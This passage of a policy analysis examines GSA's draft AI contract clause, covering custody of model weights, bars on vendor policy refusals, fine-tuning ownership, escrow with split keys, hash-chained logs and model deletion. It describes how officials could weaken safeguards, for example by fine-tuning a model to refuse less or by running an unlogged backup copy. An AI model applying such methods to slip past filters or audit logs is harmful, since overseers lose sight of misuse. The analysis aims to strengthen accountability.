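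A heavily revised draft followed on June 17. GSA cited the complexity of the issue and asked for comments by August 3, before any "deviation and/or formal rulemaking" (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). A deviation would let GSA use the clause before completing a formal rule, so the clause could take effect fairly quickly. It was still a proposal when comments closed, and neither draft binds anyone unless GSA adopts it.

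If GSA does, the effects could reach well beyond civilian offices. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, notes that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies place a substantial share of the orders under GSA's contracts.

The table compares the two drafts on the five powers that make up custody.

| Power | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
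| Having a readable copy | The vendor keeps its base model and has no express duty to deliver weights | The same, but the vendor must help the government move custom models elsewhere |
| Having machines to run it | Whatever the two sides agree | The same. The company that hosts the model gets duties of its own |
| Changing the gate | The vendor may not refuse work because of its own policies, but need not alter the weights | The same, with notice of more kinds of change |
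| Seeing the logs | The government owns them. Vendor staff may read its data only when strictly necessary | The government owns them. Technical controls keep vendor staff from reading its data in normal operation |
| Ending use | The government can suspend use. The vendor cannot revoke the license during the contract | The same |

### A license to use, and a bar on refusing

The March draft would give the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". That is about as broad as the term the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. But it is a license to use the system through "agreed-upon methods", so it would not entitle an agency to a copy of the weights.

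Under the March draft, the system must not refuse to produce answers or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor does not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The effect on a safeguard therefore depends on whether it is trained into the model. Suppose a vendor's policy forbids compiling profiles of protesters. The vendor would have to turn off a classifier that blocks such requests from government users, but would not have to retrain a model that declines them because of its training. A filter that enforces a law could presumably stay, since obeying the law is not discretionary. However, the draft does not define "discretionary", and it has no exception for filters against especially dangerous requests.

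This gives vendors a reason to build their limits into the weights, which the clause does not require them to change. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, under a different law, counted such training as manipulation. A vendor that sells to both civilian agencies and the military could therefore find it risky to impose a limit the government dislikes through either filters or training. The March draft let the two sides rewrite these paragraphs for an individual order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have negotiated an exception for its safety stack.

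In June GSA narrowed the license, which is now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this among the main protections vendors gained. An agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims would have no license to analyze phone records with it, even if the analysis were lawful.

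Letson and colleagues point out that the bar on policy refusals stayed. A vendor could argue that it may still block work outside the contract's scope, because it would be enforcing the contract rather than a discretionary policy. That seems reasonable, but a classifier would have to recognize which requests fall outside the scope, and the same phone records might be relevant both to out-of-scope work and to a fraud case.

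The license also remains irrevocable, and the Business Software Alliance warns that this might stop a vendor from suspending a customer for breach or misuse. An agency that pays benefits has good reason to want such a term, but the term applies whether the vendor objects to a lawful policy or has found an office using the model illegally. In either case, the vendor might have to continue the service and take its complaint to the contracting officer.

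Both drafts may also limit vendors' safeguards by requiring models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which come from a July 2025 executive order and later White House guidance. Under the June wording, a vendor must not deliberately embed "partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) or other settings. The government can test for this without disclosing its tests, and can end the contract if the vendor fails to fix a problem.

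An official could argue that a refusal to help with surveillance is an ideological judgment, even if the vendor trained it into the weights. The Business Software Alliance reads the neutrality principle as suggesting that vendors may not filter a model's outputs. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT, which represents small software companies, raises the possibility that an official could use secret tests against a vendor that had negotiated too hard. GSA softened the penalty in June. It must now give written notice explaining the basis for a termination and cap what the vendor owes for removing the system.

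### When an agency pays to fine-tune a model

The hardest custody question in the clause is who may keep a fine-tuned model. Suppose a benefits agency pays a vendor to train its model further on 50,000 past decisions, so that it drafts letters the way the agency's best caseworkers do. The vendor starts with its existing weights, *W*, and the training changes them slightly:

*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*

The agency's money and data produced the change, Δ*W*, but it is useless without the vendor's original weights, which still supply nearly all of the model's abilities. If the vendor adjusts every weight, the result is a complete new file the same size as the original. Anyone who can run that file has both a tool for drafting benefit letters and, in effect, the vendor's general model.

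The vendor could instead save the change separately in a small file called an adapter. For each large table of weights, the adapter has two thin tables, which the software multiplies together to get the change. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million weights. An adapter for it might need two tables of 10,000 by 16:

2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, or about 0.3% of the original.

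The vendor can hand over an adapter without giving away its base weights, but the adapter normally works only with the model it was trained for.

Both drafts give the government ownership of "custom developments" and let the vendor keep its base models. The March definition of custom developments expressly includes models changed by fine-tuning. This division is easy to apply to an adapter, which the agency would own while the vendor owned everything else. It does not work for a complete new file of weights, because the agency's part and the vendor's part are the same set of numbers. The agency could cite the wording that reserves "customized or enhanced models" for the government's exclusive use, and the vendor could reply that custom developments exclude property that existed before the contract. Both arguments have merit, and the clause does not settle who gets the file.

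Under the March draft, the vendor may store the custom model during the contract and use it only for the contract's purposes. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the model and certify the deletion. The draft does not require the vendor to hand over a copy first, and the government's license to the base model ends at the same time. An agency that does not get a copy before then could therefore lose a model it paid for and owns.

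An agency can avoid losing a custom model if its contracting officer tells the vendor in writing not to delete it, or if the two sides agree on different terms in the order. The agency could also cite a ban on technology that requires "additional licensing" or creates "vendor dependencies", since a custom model that runs only with the vendor's permission arguably does both.

The June draft gives the agency a better claim to a copy of the weights. The vendor must provide tools that help the government move its custom developments to another service, according to the wording reproduced in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. But GSA also added that a vendor need not disclose its model weights. Crowell & Moring describe this as an exception to the duty to supply documents, so it may mean only that a vendor can prove its compliance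 without sending in the weights. If the exception is broader, the draft requires the vendor to help move weights that it is also allowed to keep secret.

An adapter would be the obvious compromise, but the agency could use it only where the vendor's base model is available. To move to a competitor, it would probably have to pay to repeat the training on its 50,000 decisions.

If the vendor delivers a complete, unencrypted file, the agency gets a readable copy of a model very close to the base model. A fine-tuning order could then turn a vendor-hosted purchase into an agency-hosted one without any negotiation over the weights. The order might appear to be for better letters. A vendor can reduce this risk by using an adapter or by stating in the order that the tuned model stays on the vendor's machines.

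An agency could also use fine-tuning to get around the rule that a vendor need not alter its weights. If it wanted fewer refusals, it could order a fine-tuned model as a custom development, much as the Pentagon apparently sought to do with OpenAI's "mission models". The government would own the model, and the vendor would have to keep it confidential and could not offer it to anyone else. Confidentiality is sensible for a model trained on personal files, but it would also mean that few outsiders knew how the model behaved.

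Vendors object to these ownership terms for commercial reasons. The Business Software Alliance explains that vendors ordinarily own custom work and license it to the customer for the length of the contract. It worries that the definition would capture fine-tuning that improves a vendor's commercial product for everyone. ACT was glad that GSA had at least clarified in June that companies keep their rights in weights they developed before the contract or independently of it.

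The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposes giving the government unlimited rights in custom developments, while the vendor keeps the right to reuse them. That works for a set of prompts or a workflow. For a complete fine-tuned model, it could be worse for the vendor than GSA's version, because unlimited rights would let the government give other companies the model file, which includes the base weights. The group would also limit custom developments to items the contract names as deliverables, so a careful vendor could keep the model off the list of deliverables.

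### Deletion runs one way

Both drafts require the vendor to delete the government's data and custom developments when the contract ends, including backups and anything derived from them. The March draft does not require the government to delete the vendor's model. The June draft very likely does not either, because its deletion paragraph applies only to the vendor, and neither Letson and colleagues nor Crowell & Moring lists such a requirement among the changes.

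The draft clause doesn't require an agency to delete its copy of a model, probably because GSA had vendor-hosted services in mind. An agency that uses a model over a network has no copy to delete. If an agency does have a copy, the vendor's own terms can require deletion, as Google's do for its air-gapped machines, because the clause overrides only terms that conflict with it.

A fine-tuned model is again the difficult case, because it contains the vendor's base weights. If the government owns the model, the clause would override a vendor's demand to delete it, and the agency could keep the base weights after its license to use them had expired. The vendor might sue over the use of the weights, but it would have no deletion duty to enforce.

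Requiring the vendor to delete government data could also destroy evidence. GSA defines government data to include logs and metadata, except technical records that reveal nothing about the government's use. A vendor would have to erase most of its records of what officials did with the model, unless the agency told it not to. Both drafts require the vendor to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but someone has to notice the incident first. If a whistleblower comes forward a year after the contract ends, an investigator may have only the agency's records.

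Industry groups want to weaken the deletion duty. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that companies cannot immediately purge every backup and that courts or regulators sometimes require them to keep data. The Business Software Alliance adds that FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, requires vendors to retain some logs. These companies mainly want to avoid expensive changes to their systems. The exceptions they propose would also help an investigator, but would keep personal information on vendors' machines for longer.

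### Whether "eyes off" hides misuse

The March draft requires "eyes off" handling of government data. Vendor staff may read it only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. The vendor must log and justify each instance and let the government see the log. This helps protect people whose files pass through the model. It also limits what a faction inside the vendor could learn about the government, because someone at the agency could notice unexplained access.

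GSA made its draft AI clause stricter in June. Vendors must use access controls and encryption that prevent staff from seeing government data in normal operation, and the audit log must track activity "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Letson and colleagues advise vendors to check whether their systems can do this and to budget for changes.

Suppose an official at the benefits agency starts using the model to find claimants who have criticized the minister in their letters. A vendor might investigate such misuse on its commercial service by reading some of the requests. Under the March draft, its staff could read the agency's requests only if the misuse counted as an "incident". The federal definition that GSA adopted covers violations of law and of acceptable use policies, as well as break-ins, so illegal searches might well qualify. But the vendor would need some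 reason for suspicion before its staff looked. The agency could also see in a log that someone had looked, and a friend with access to the log might warn the official.

Under the June draft, the vendor might see from its audit log that one account had sent thousands of requests at odd hours, but not that they concerned the minister's critics. Software could still screen the text, because the "eyes off" rules restrict only people, but it is less clear whether the vendor may run a misuse classifier on government data. The Business Software Alliance points out that the permitted uses do not expressly include security, and it asks GSA to add security and abuse prevention. Even if GSA agrees, an alarm from the classifier is of limited use if nobody at the company may read the request that triggered it.

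The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to clarify whether human review for safety or "abuse moderation" is prohibited, even when the government requests it. As written, "eyes off" would take away the most common way for a vendor to confirm suspected misuse, though the vendor could still notice signs of it.

That leaves most of the work to the agency. The vendor has to supply tools that let the government keep detailed records of how the system processes its data. In the March draft, the system must also summarize its intermediate steps and record which model it chose for a request and why. These records would be useful to an inspector, but the March draft does not require the agency to turn on the record-keeping, keep the records for any length of time, or show them to anyone outside the office that uses the model.

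### Notice when the gate changes

A vendor would have seven days to notify the government after identifying a change that weakens a model's guardrails. The March version can be read to cover only changes "impacting lawful usage". The June version drops those words and applies to any material reduction in safety guardrails or behavioral constraints.

This may be the clause's most useful provision against a faction with members in both the government and the vendor. If a sympathetic employee at the vendor relaxed the filters for one office, the vendor would have to tell the contracting officer, who might work outside that office and ask why. An employee who kept quiet would be hiding a breach of contract from both the company and the government.

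The June draft also requires 30 days' notice before planned material changes, including the replacement of a model. This gives an agency worried about losing a model it relies on some of the continuity it might otherwise seek by hosting a copy. But the rule could delay a vendor from making its gate stricter. ACT quotes a definition of "material change" that includes any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the service, which seems to cover a new filter.

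The Business Software Alliance complains that the 30-day wait would hold up urgent security fixes. That looks overstated, since Letson and colleagues describe a separate rule under which a vendor gives immediate notice of emergency changes. A vendor that discovers a new kind of misuse could plausibly use that rule, though improvements that are merely desirable would have to wait the 30 days.

### Who has to comply

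The March draft covered contracts for any kind of AI and made the main contractor responsible for every company behind the AI. The June draft covers only large language models that process government data, and it excludes models that are built into common commercial products, such as word processors, or are incidental to the purchase. ACT points out that ChatGPT might become so widespread that it counts as a common product and is exempt, while a specialized medical model from a small company would have to comply.

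GSA also replaced the single category of "service provider" with four roles. A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished application to officials. On Maven, for instance, OpenAI would be a developer, the cloud company an operator, and Palantir probably both integrator and service provider. This improves how the clause handles custody, because the cloud company and the company that sets the guardrails would each have their own duties. The contractor must pass the relevant duties down to each company or obtain a signed statement that the company has met them.

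Contractors doubt they can meet the draft clause's duties. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that large AI developers sell on fixed terms and will not accept a reseller's extra conditions. Developers of open-weight models may have no contract with the reseller. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, calls the duties unworkable for them, though it welcomed the narrower license and the protection of vendors' property.

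A recent law could create another gap for military orders. According to the Business Software Alliance, it will bar the Pentagon from requiring such terms in subcontracts for commercial products unless the terms are on a list the Pentagon has yet to publish. The same GSA contract might then bind a model's developer when a civilian agency places the order but not when the Pentagon does.

GSA has reasons to want the whole chain covered. It asked the public whether the clause addresses foreign owners who could covertly change a model, and thereby alter the government's data or decisions, while the contractor stayed the same. The March draft banned foreign AI, which would have ruled out Mistral's models. The June draft would require contractors to "maximize" their use of models under American control and would allow incidental foreign components if they create no security risk.

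The June draft also protects "background data", meaning material a contractor already owned, such as manuals the model uses when generating answers. The government would still own the answers, even if they repeat parts of those manuals. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that this could transfer a company's property without payment.

The same group suggests that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading developers and give contractors a list of those that have accepted. GSA already bargains directly with some of them, as it did for the discount on Claude, and has far more influence than a reseller. It could use those talks to settle who may keep a fine-tuned model before an agency orders one.

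## Contract clauses on escrow, logging and deletion

GSA's draft does not fully cover deleting an agency's copy of a model or keeping logs, but an agency and a vendor could add their own terms on both. They could also use escrow, an older practice from software contracts, to protect the agency if the vendor stops supplying the model.

### Escrow: a spare copy with a third party

Software customers have long worried about losing a supplier. A bank may depend on a program that only its developer can repair, because the developer keeps the source code (the program's human-readable text). Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits the code with a neutral company, which hands it to the customer if the developer fails in a way specified in the agreement. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, Baldia's practice note for lawyers, describes a contract among the developer (the depositor),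 the customer (the beneficiary) and an agent that stores the code, documentation and other essential materials.

Lawyers call the agreed failures "release conditions". The checklist in Overly and Karlyn's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* includes insolvency, bankruptcy, the end of support and breach of the license. It also covers the developer's duty to keep the deposit up to date and the customer's right to have the agent verify it. Bankruptcy was the main cause of releases at the end of the dot-com boom, but lack of support had overtaken it by 2021, according to *Please Release my Escrow* (2021), a post by the escrow agent Escode. Lawyers changed the release conditions in almost all the agreements they reviewed, so there is plenty of precedent for writing special ones.

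A model released from escrow would be usable sooner than released source code. Escode warns customers that they will have to read the code, rebuild the program and put it back into service themselves. An agency that received readable weights, the software to run them and a suitable server might have the model working within a day.

If the vendor deposited the weights unencrypted, the escrow agent would have a readable copy of a frontier model, and one dishonest employee could leak it. The vendor can instead encrypt the deposit and give the key to others. It can also split the key so that no holder can use it alone, with a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The vendor chooses a straight line that has the value 7 where *x* is zero:

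*y* = 7 + 3*x*

It then gives each of three institutions one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One institution alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

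The choice of institutions matters more than the mathematics. If all three key holders answer to the president, he may be able to order a release regardless of the contract's terms. A better group might be the agency's inspector general, an arbitrator chosen by both sides, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Including the GAO carries some legal risk because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. The GAO's role might have to be limited to confirming that a release condition had occurred.

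A model contract could use wording like this:

> Within 14 days of installing a model version, the vendor shall deposit an encrypted copy with the escrow agent, together with the software and filters needed to run it. The agent shall hold no part of the key. The key holders may release the deposit only if two of the three certify in writing that the vendor has become insolvent or has stopped the service for ten days without a right to do so. The agency shall run a released copy only with the filters and logging that applied before its release.

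The clause mainly restrains the vendor, which could no longer leave the agency without a model by withdrawing. Requiring two key holders also restrains the agency, because an official who just wanted a readable copy would have to persuade two outside institutions that the vendor had failed.

The words "without a right to do so" are likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose a vendor suspends an office that it believes is using its model for illegal surveillance. If any interruption permits release, suspension, the vendor's only sanction, would give the office's agency its own copy of the weights. If the vendor can prevent release just by alleging misuse, the escrow offers little protection against the "operational veto" that the Pentagon complained about. Someone has to decide whether the suspension was justified, and the key holders would need evidence of what the office had done. "Breach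 of the license", an ordinary condition for releasing source code, would be an even worse condition for releasing weights, because the two sides might disagree about what the license allows.

Escrow is also slow. Even a decision within ten days, which would be fast for an arbitrator, would come too late for a commander who had just lost access to the model. An agency with no spare servers would also need time to get some. The contract could require the vendor to keep the service running during any dispute, but then the vendor could not quickly stop misuse. Once released, the model would start to become outdated immediately, because the escrow agent has no newer version to provide.

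Even if nobody ever requests its release, the deposit creates another copy of the weights, held by another custodian. Each new version adds a copy until the escrow agent deletes the old one. The agent may need security clearances to store a version made for classified work. Testing the deposit also requires decrypting it, which briefly creates a readable copy, so the test should take place on a locked machine like the ones Google uses for Gemini. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a model that the vendor hosts and could switch off. They are harder to justify where the agency already has a running copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

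### Logging: records that the operator cannot rewrite

The public parts of frontier AI contracts contain little about logs. More detailed terms appear in settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and has taken action against several companies over their AI systems.

One of them, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five. The company also had to produce records within ten days of a written request and let the FTC interview any employee who agreed to talk. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its stores, accepted a stricter duty in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). If it uses automated biometric surveillance again, it must document what its staff do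 in response to each match or alert.

A government contract could borrow that last idea. A vendor's log normally ends when the service returns an answer, but an inspector also wants to know whether an officer acted on it. An agency could require this record for answers that identify a person or recommend the use of force, but not for routine summaries.

For every request, the log should contain the user's name, the office, the time, the full question and answer, the exact version of the model, and any decision by a filter. For sensitive work, it should also contain the legal authority or case number, because without that a reader could not tell a lawful search for someone's phone from an unlawful one. The log should also record every change to accounts, filters and routing, and every time someone loads a model or copies its files.

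Administrators can usually edit ordinary logs, so the clause has to make a change detectable. The software can do this by linking the records. It calculates a hash, a short code of the same general kind as a checksum, from each new record and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If an administrator alters a record in a hash-chained log, that record's hash changes, and so does every later one. The administrator could recalculate the whole chain, but if the system sends the latest hash to someone outside the office every day, the new hashes won't match the outsider's copies. A hash reveals nothing useful about the records, so even a vendor without security clearances could receive one from a classified system.

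The contract might then provide:

> The operator shall record every request, answer, filter decision, change of settings, and loading or copying of a model. Nobody may edit or delete a record for five years. The operator shall send the records to the inspector general within 24 hours, and their latest hash to the inspector general, the vendor and the responsible committees of Congress.

This restrains the office that uses the model, the people who operate the platform, and the vendor's staff, who could no longer quietly loosen a filter for a friend in the military.

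A single file of every question that weapons scientists or intelligence analysts have asked would be a tempting target for a foreign spy. Sending full copies to a committee, an inspector general and a vendor would create three such targets. If the agency instead held the only copy and outsiders had a right to inspect it, the hashes would prove only that something was missing if records disappeared. A reasonable compromise is to keep a second copy on the same classified network, on a machine that only the inspector general's staff administer. Committees with security clearances could receive request counts, filter changes and notices of serious incidents, and could ask for the logged text when they had a reason.

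The vendor can help without reading the text. When its classifier flags a record, the system could give the vendor the record number and a category such as "surveillance". A vendor's engineer might be unable to open record 48,211 but could ask the inspector general to review it. The engineer might never learn the result, which is frustrating for the vendor but much better than having nobody review the record.

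An inspector general will not always be able to examine the log either. The Inspector General Act lets the defense secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some sensitive matters, including operational plans and intelligence, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. President Trump also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Congressional committees are harder to remove, but members of the president's own party may not want to investigate him. If several recipients hold the hash, nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed just because one of them has been dismissed.

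Recipients may also have far too many records to read. About half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day. If each makes ten requests, the log grows by five million records a day. An investigator who read one a minute for eight hours would read 480, so reading them all would take more than 10,000 investigators. Reading a random sample of one record in a thousand would take about ten investigators.

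A sample that small can still find repeated misuse. If a group makes *m* improper requests, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is:

1 − 0.999ᵐ

The chance that the sample includes at least one improper request is about 10% if there are 100 such requests, 63% if there are 1,000 and 95% if there are 3,000. The true chances of detection are lower, because the person reading the sample must also recognize the request as improper. Sampling would therefore protect fairly well against a program of mass surveillance but poorly against a few carefully chosen questions about a political rival. Software that searches the whole log for names of judges, journalists and legislators might catch some of those questions.

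The most serious weakness is that a log covers only the copies that somebody knows about and has connected to it. If an administrator restores a backup on another server and leaves logging off, the log's hash chain stays intact. The only clue may be a record of the files being copied, which exists only if logging was already on at the time. Inspectors could also compare the log with the agency's GPU use, though only for machines on their list. If a server was busy all weekend but the log shows no requests, inspectors should visit it.

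### Deletion: erasing the copies on the list

An agency needs to know where every copy of a model is before it can delete them all, so it should keep an inventory of each copy's location, version, custodian, purpose and key holder. It has to update the inventory whenever someone installs, moves or backs up a model. If it waited until the last day of the contract to assemble the inventory, it would have to rely on the memory of people who may have left.

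The main federal guidance on erasing data is Special Publication 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (September 2025), replaced one from 2014. "Sanitization" means making data infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard presume that organizations know where their information is, and warn that any that don't will probably lose control of some of it.

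The draft describes three methods. "Clearing" a drive means overwriting it or resetting it through its normal controls, which stops simple attempts at recovery. "Purging" it means using stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even by a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the drive usable. "Destroying" it means melting, burning or otherwise ruining it.

Overwriting is a poor way to delete a frontier model's weights, because modern flash drives have spare space that ordinary commands cannot reach. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, only 900 of which the user can address. Parts of the weights could remain in the other 124. A fragment of a model is much less useful than the whole, but a vendor that has invested billions of dollars in the model will reasonably want the drive purged or destroyed.

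Cryptographic erase is faster. If every copy of the data on a drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes the data unreadable. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that this may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage, since the customer cannot reach the physical drives. A large advantage for weights is that it also disables encrypted copies nobody remembered to list. But it fails if someone kept the key or ever saved a decrypted copy. A key is only a few dozen characters long, so it is much easier to hide than a terabyte of weights.

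NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so a contract for classified work should adopt the methods expressly. The agency must also comply with the Federal Records Act, which restricts the destruction of government records. Logs are likely to count as records, and a model fine-tuned on case files conceivably might. A model contract could therefore say:

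> Within 30 days after the contract ends, the agency shall purge or destroy every copy of the model, destroy its keys, and give the vendor and the inspector general a certificate for each device. A senior official shall swear that, after a documented search, the official knows of no other copy. The inspector general may inspect any site on the inventory. The agency may keep a copy that the law requires it to preserve, if it identifies the copy and the legal reason.

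Blancco, which sells erasure software, says that a certificate under the new NIST edition should include details such as the device's manufacturer, model and serial number and the method used. It also explains that the edition distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erasing operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. An inspector should ask for both. The edition also covers how far to trust a manufacturer's built-in erasing commands, according to NIST's announcement of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*.

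The clause binds the agency and any contractor that holds a copy on its behalf. It does not cover the vendor's original, and it serves no purpose for a model whose weights are public.

### What the FTC has made companies delete

The FTC has required several companies to delete trained models. Everalbum had to delete every model or algorithm it had developed using its app users' faces within 90 days, and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep some material, Everalbum had to describe the material and the legal reason, then delete the material within 30 days after the requirement ended. The company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Mintz lists later settlements of this kind with WW International (and its subsidiary Kurbo), Edmodo, and Rite Aid.

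The FTC's order against Rite Aid also covered copies held by third parties. The company had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Within 60 days it also had to identify third parties that had received the images or models, tell them to delete their copies, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. But this applied only to third parties "other than government entities", so Rite Aid did not have to ask police forces to delete any copies they had received.

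A more recent case suggests that a confirmation of deletion may contain little detail. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on it. CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, a Reuters report, adds that Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. Clarifai had also told Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but the report does not mention whether customers, who have included the US military, had received the models.

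These cases are good evidence that it is practical to require a company to delete a model by a deadline, with a named person who may go to prison for lying about it. They are weaker evidence that the models are gone, because the FTC relied largely on statements from the companies, and nobody outside them can search every disk they have ever used.

The FTC also had power over the companies it dealt with. An AI vendor that wants its weights back from the Pentagon has no comparable power. It can sue for breach of contract, but it cannot demand records within ten days or threaten an official with civil penalties. An official who swore falsely could face prosecution, but the Justice Department, part of the same government, would decide whether to bring charges.

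### Four copies at the end of a contract

Suppose a US agency has run a closed model on its own servers for two years, and the contract expires on June 30. The inventory lists four copies of the weights. The production copy serves the agency's staff. A backup is in commercial cloud storage. A contractor has an unencrypted copy at the site where it tests new software. The escrow agent has an encrypted copy, and three institutions each hold part of the key.

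The agency had hoped to renew, and its lawyers request the escrow copy, arguing that the vendor has ended support. Two key holders refuse because the contract expired, and expiry is not a release condition. The agent has to keep the deposit during the three-week dispute, since deleting it would settle the question in the vendor's favor. A deletion clause with a fixed deadline and no exception for disputes could have required the agent to delete the copy before anyone decided who was entitled to it.

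Meanwhile, the inspector general's staff compare the inventory with the log. They find that on March 3 somebody made a fifth copy by restoring the backup to a server at the test site to investigate a fault, and that there is no record of anyone removing it. This was an honest mistake, and the agency adds the copy to the list. Without a record of every time the model was copied or loaded, it might have stayed on the server for years.

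| Copy | How it ends | Evidence | What the evidence cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The agency stops the model, purges the drives and destroys the keys | Final log entries and a certificate for each drive, with an inspector present | That someone copied the weights earlier |
| Backup | The agency destroys the key, and the cloud company deletes the file | A record from the key system and the company's certificate | That someone kept the key |
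| Test site, including the restored copy | The contractor purges or destroys every drive that held the weights | The contractor's certificates and an inspection | That an engineer moved the files elsewhere |
| Escrow | The agent deletes the deposit, and the key holders destroy their shares | Certificates from the agent and the key holders | That someone made a copy during a test |

The escrow copy is the easiest to disable. Rebuilding its key takes two of the three shares, so nobody can decrypt the copy once any two holders have destroyed theirs. The test site's copy is the hardest to disable because it was unencrypted and destroying a key has no effect on it.

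Suppose an engineer at the test site copied the weights to a portable drive in the first month, before the contractor turned on logging for file copies, and keeps the drive at home. The escrow agent deletes its deposit, the inspector finds nothing wrong, and each certificate is accurate. An official truthfully swears that the agency knows of no other copy. The copy on the drive is still outside anyone's control, and whoever has it needs only a suitable server to run the model ungated.

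No certificate can rule out an unknown copy of the weights. An inspector can prove that another copy exists by finding it, but finding nothing on a thousand disks shows only that those disks are clean. The parties can make an unknown copy less likely by keeping the weights encrypted from the first day, limiting the number of people who can read them, and recording every copy. They have to do this during the contract, because by June 30 it is too late and the vendor has little more than the agency's word to rely on.

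The agency may also have a good reason to delay deletion. If a whistleblower had complained in May that an office was using the model to profile journalists, an investigator might need the exact version to check what it could have produced for the office. The legal exception would let the inspector general keep one sealed copy, as long as the agency listed it and deleted it when the case closed. A faction could try to use the same exception to keep the model, so someone outside the agency should confirm that the investigation is real.

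### When both sides agree to waive a clause

The basic weakness of all these clauses is that the agency and the vendor, who wrote them, can usually change them. A short amendment could remove a release condition, keep the logs inside one office or postpone deletion "until further notice". The parties might not even need an amendment. Nothing happens if the agency sends no certificates and the vendor doesn't ask for them, and a vendor that hopes to win the next contract has a reason not to ask.

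The objection is especially strong for military AI, where amendments may be secret. Lawfare argues that enforcing the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract depends on authorities the government controls. Even if the contract does apply the law as it stood at signing, as OpenAI claims, OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree to amend that term.

Adding an escrow agent makes the contract slightly harder to change. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, all three parties sign a software escrow agreement, so the vendor and customer would normally need the agent's signature to amend it. But the agent is a paid supplier and has little reason to refuse if both of its clients want the change. Key holders with their own legal duties would be harder to persuade, and they would have to produce their key shares, whereas an agent only has to agree to an amendment.

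Congress could make the main duties harder to waive by putting them into law. An amendment weakening those duties could take effect only 30 days after the inspector general and the responsible committees receive it. The agency could also be required to file deletion certificates with those offices, so that someone with no commercial stake in the agency's business would notice if one were missing. If the agency needed to keep a model running after its contract expired because of an emergency, the law could allow that immediately and require notice within a few days. The government would keep most of the flexibility it needs, but a faction that wanted a waiver would have to explain it to people outside its own circle or break the law by hiding it.

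Settlements with the FTC show how an outside body can prevent the parties to a contract from waiving its duties. Everalbum could not cancel its duties by private agreement with its users or customers. Its order lasts at least 20 years, and the company may owe civil penalties for each violation. In Rite Aid's case, a federal court kept jurisdiction over changes to the order and its enforcement.

But an enforcer can also choose not to require deletion, as the FTC did in its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid. Hughes and Whitford, in MLex's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026), report that on the day the settlement was released, Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained on the table. The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* quotes Douglas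 Farrar, a former FTC official, complaining that the commission had let Clarifai keep its models. Clarifai deleted them within weeks, after some Democrats had criticized the settlement. It is unclear whether the criticism was the reason, but a member of Congress who asks for written confirmation of deletion can sometimes get it without an order.

Private citizens can enforce some promises too. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a contractor that lies to the government to get paid, and keep part of the money recovered. A cloud company that billed an agency for deleting a model it had secretly kept could face such a suit. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the case, and nobody can bring a similar claim against the agency under the law.

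A statute therefore makes these safeguards more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee them. A president with a cooperative Congress could repeal it, and one with loyal appointees might ignore it for some time. But he would have to act through people and institutions that have their own copies of the log, shares of the key and legal duties, and any of them might object. An agency and its vendor, by contrast, can quietly amend a contract without involving anyone else.
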